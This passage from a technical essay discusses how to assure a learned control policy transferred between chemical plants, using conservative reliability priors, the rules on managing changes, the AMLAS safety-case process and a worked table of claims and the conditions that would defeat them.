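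Pr(X₁ ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8

Pr(X₂ ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8

Pr(X₂ ≤ X₁) = φ

The parameter φ expresses how sure the engineer is that the new plant is no worse than the old one. For the car, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set φ to 0.9 because adverse driving conditions were rarer in summer (9 per cent of scenarios, compared with 14 per cent).

The aim is to show that X₂ is at most 0.001. With φ = 0.9, the following prior satisfies all three statements and is as unfavourable as possible.

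| Prior probability | X₁ | X₂ | Weight after 1,000 clean days at the old plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.633 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just over 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | just over 0.001 | just over 0.001 | 0.037 |

Each weight is the prior probability times (1 − X₁)^1000, the chance of a clean record. The new plant is good enough in the first two rows, so the confidence that it is good enough is the sum of those two weights, 0.633, divided by the sum of all the weights. This gives 82 per cent, up from 80 per cent before the record. About 160 clean days at the new plant would have raised it by the same amount.

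Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues equate 1,000 old trials with about 120 new ones. They also report a confidence of 0.899 after 1,000 old trials and 200 new ones, which is too high for a worst case because the prior in the table gives 0.847. With either figure, old evidence is worth only a fraction of new evidence.

How large a fraction depends very strongly on φ:

| Confidence that the new plant is no worse | What 1,000 clean days at the old plant are worth |
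|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 days at the new plant |
| 95% | 530 days |
| 90% | 160 days |
| 87.5% | nothing |

A 5 per cent doubt about the comparison removes almost half the value of the record. If φ, the confidence in the comparison, is below 87.5 per cent, the clean record lowers the worst-case confidence. This is because a long clean record may mean that the old plant is unusually easy, and under the worst-case prior the new plant is difficult precisely when the old one is easy. Even with φ at 90 per cent, the benefit peaks after about 2,200 clean days, and the record is never worth more than about 260 days at the new plant.

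*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a similar effect in software testing. When the prior evidence is weak, failure-free runs can eventually undermine conservative confidence, so it recommends gathering enough other evidence before assessors start testing.

Plant B has a higher gain and a longer dead time than plant A, so nobody who had measured it could say with 90 per cent confidence that it was no worse than plant A. The third vessel from the earlier sections is also harder to control than plant A, so although the policy should be stable there, this method gives the owner no credit for plant A's record. The case for the third vessel has to come from measurements of that vessel.

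Incident-free days on the new plant count in full. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a self-driving car's deployment expands in stages. The early stages limit the risk, and each incident-free period tightens the conservative prediction for the next. An owner who raises a policy's authority in steps could do the same calculation, if each step counts only the hours that apply to the new level of authority.

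### Rules on changing a controller

Safety law applies to a transferred controller mostly through its rules on changes. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety management rule covers plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires written procedures for managing changes to technology and equipment, except replacements in kind. The procedures must address the technical basis of each change and its effect on safety. A significant modification also needs a safety review before start-up.

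A learned temperature controller is hardly a replacement in kind, since it responds to errors differently from the PI controller it replaces. The procedure should also cover changes to the plant. If maintenance staff fit a larger steam valve, they change the loop without touching the policy, and they may not know that the policy's approval depended on the old valve.

European law regulates machine learning more directly. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires third-party assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Keeping the learned policy out of the safety functions is therefore prudent for legal as well as technical reasons.

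### A safety case for the third vessel

A safety case can set out the technical basis of a change. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process for writing one about a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces evidence and part of the argument. The full process is substantial. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, lists 34 items of evidence.

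*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training data, so the developers write plans for training and testing instead. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal at least 60 per cent of the time, collide with an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It reached the goal in 60.2 per cent of the developers' 1,000 trials and also passed the verification team's 500 general trials. The team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose from about 16 steps to 23, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements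 and the developers had to return to an earlier stage.

This is a good argument for testing difficult cases separately. However, the passes were weaker evidence than they look. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would score 60.2 per cent or better in more than a fifth of such tests, and an average of 16 steps doesn't show that every mission took fewer than 20.

If a policy's weights are frozen, the account of how the developers trained it still applies when the policy moves to a new plant. The scope describes the old plant, so engineers have to rewrite it and the requirements, check whether the training covered plants like the new one, and repeat verification and deployment.

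For the third vessel, the main claim might be that the policy can control the vessel's temperature at full production and 69 per cent authority without an unacceptable risk of overheating the product. The earlier commissioning rule allows at most 69 per cent authority for this vessel. The claim leaves out low production because the same policy became unstable there at full authority, and nobody has tested it there at 69 per cent.

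| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installed policy is the one that engineers assessed | Its commands match the original's on recorded readings; plant A's record shows that the software runs for years | Same software version, scaling and reading interval | Any change to these, or readings outside the range the software has handled |
| The loop is stable | The plant test puts kθ at 4.55 at most, or 3.1 at this authority, against a limit of 6.28 | First-order response, time constant near 10 minutes, policy behaves like the PI rule | Swings that die out more slowly than the model predicts, or a linear piece with twice the gain |
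| Limits hold even if the valve sticks 20 points too far open | A separate trip set no more than 10 points above the set-point, calculated for the largest plausible gain and dead time | The product decomposes 15 points above the set-point, and the trip valve closes promptly | A failed trip test, or a product that decomposes at a lower temperature |
| Control is good enough | Set-point tests, and a comparison with the existing controller under similar loads | The comparison periods had similar feed and weather | More steam use or off-specification product than before |
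| Someone or something catches later failures | Residual charts for this vessel, a log of valve movements and a tested switch to the existing controller | The valve moves enough to reveal a mismatch, and the existing controller still works | A deliberate fault that raises no alarm, or a failed switch |

Plant A's record appears only in the first row. Crashes, memory faults and lost network connections depend little on the vessel's gain, so years without them are reasonable evidence for another site with the same computers. The row also includes the range of the readings because Ariane 5 showed that even this evidence has limits.

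The last column is probably the most useful part of the table. If engineers fill it in before commissioning, the operators have an agreed reason to withdraw the policy and don't have to argue during a slow swing about whether it is serious. The rows also depend on one another. A larger steam valve would change the measured gain, which would change both the stability calculation and the trip setting, so the engineers would have to recheck both rows even if the temperature looked perfect.

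Plant B fails at the second row of the same table. At full authority kθ could be as high as 7.65, and in that worst case the policy would need to run at about 41 per cent authority to have a gain margin of 2. An owner could write an honest safety case for that weaker controller if it still controls the temperature well enough to be worth installing. But it would have less than half the gain of the controller on plant A, and plant A's four-year record includes no time at that setting.
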